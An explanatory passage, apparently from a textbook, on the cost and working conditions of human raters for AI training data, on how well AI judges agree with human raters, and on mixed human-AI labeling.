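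Experts cost more. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers at large firms at $1,000 an hour and other lawyers' time at $125, so a median comparison costs $32 for the first group and $4 for the second. These costs are estimates, since the lawyers from large firms worked for free through their firms' charitable programmes.

The training data for the summary study took raters thousands of hours. Even at 2,000 hours, comparisons would have averaged nearly two minutes each, including the written interpretations. Stiennon and colleagues required a minimum speed but paid by the hour, so raters had no direct financial reason to rush.

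Ouyang and colleagues also surveyed their raters. The 19 who replied mostly enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and appreciated the contact with researchers, though some found the tasks repetitive. The survey was anonymous, but about half the raters did not reply, and those who disliked the job may have been less likely to. It also covered only one closely supervised project, so it is weak evidence about conditions in the wider industry. The work exposed raters to some unpleasant material. Of the prompts for training the reward model, 6.9% involved sensitive content, and in one evaluation, raters judged how toxic a text was.

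### Using AI models as raters

According to the textbook, a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent, and one from a person costs at least a hundred times as much. How well one can replace the other depends on the material. Yang and colleagues gave the lawyers' tasks to the AI model GPT-5.4 and found an average correlation of 0.375 between its ranking of the three quality levels and the lawyers' combined ranking. Swapping two adjacent items in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the model and the lawyers often disagreed substantially. A smaller version of the model averaged 0.611, but with 30 tasks, some of the difference between the two models could be chance.

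The lawyers' combined ranking was close to the intended one, with a correlation of 0.908. Individual choices were right only two-thirds of the time, but the ranking pooled the choices of about 17 lawyers per pair. The correlation therefore does not show whether one AI judgement is better than one lawyer's, which is the fair comparison for a developer.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an AI judge with three human raters per task, all using the same rubrics. The AI's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.575 for image generation, but at only 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. An AI judge can therefore look like an adequate substitute for human raters on one task and be nearly useless on another, so checking it on a new kind of task requires collecting human ratings for that task.

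People and AI models can also label together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured how well different methods reproduced a set of trusted human labels. People working without AI tools matched 81% and 76% of the labels in two groups of comparisons. AI models guided by people matched 87% and 77%, rising to 93% and 84% when they could also look up similar examples that people had labelled. AI models without guidance did worse than guided ones. The guided models' advantage over unaided people was largest on questions with checkable answers, where a model can use tools to verify facts.

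Some developers send difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes choosing which comparisons people answer by how well the resulting labels would represent different kinds of user. People would then answer the comparisons where an AI model is most likely to miss a difference in what users want.

People who only check an AI model's labels may leave some of its errors uncorrected. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who reviewed AI-made labels had a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Among annotators who completed a survey of attitudes to AI, those who liked AI less were more accurate because they accepted fewer of its mistakes.
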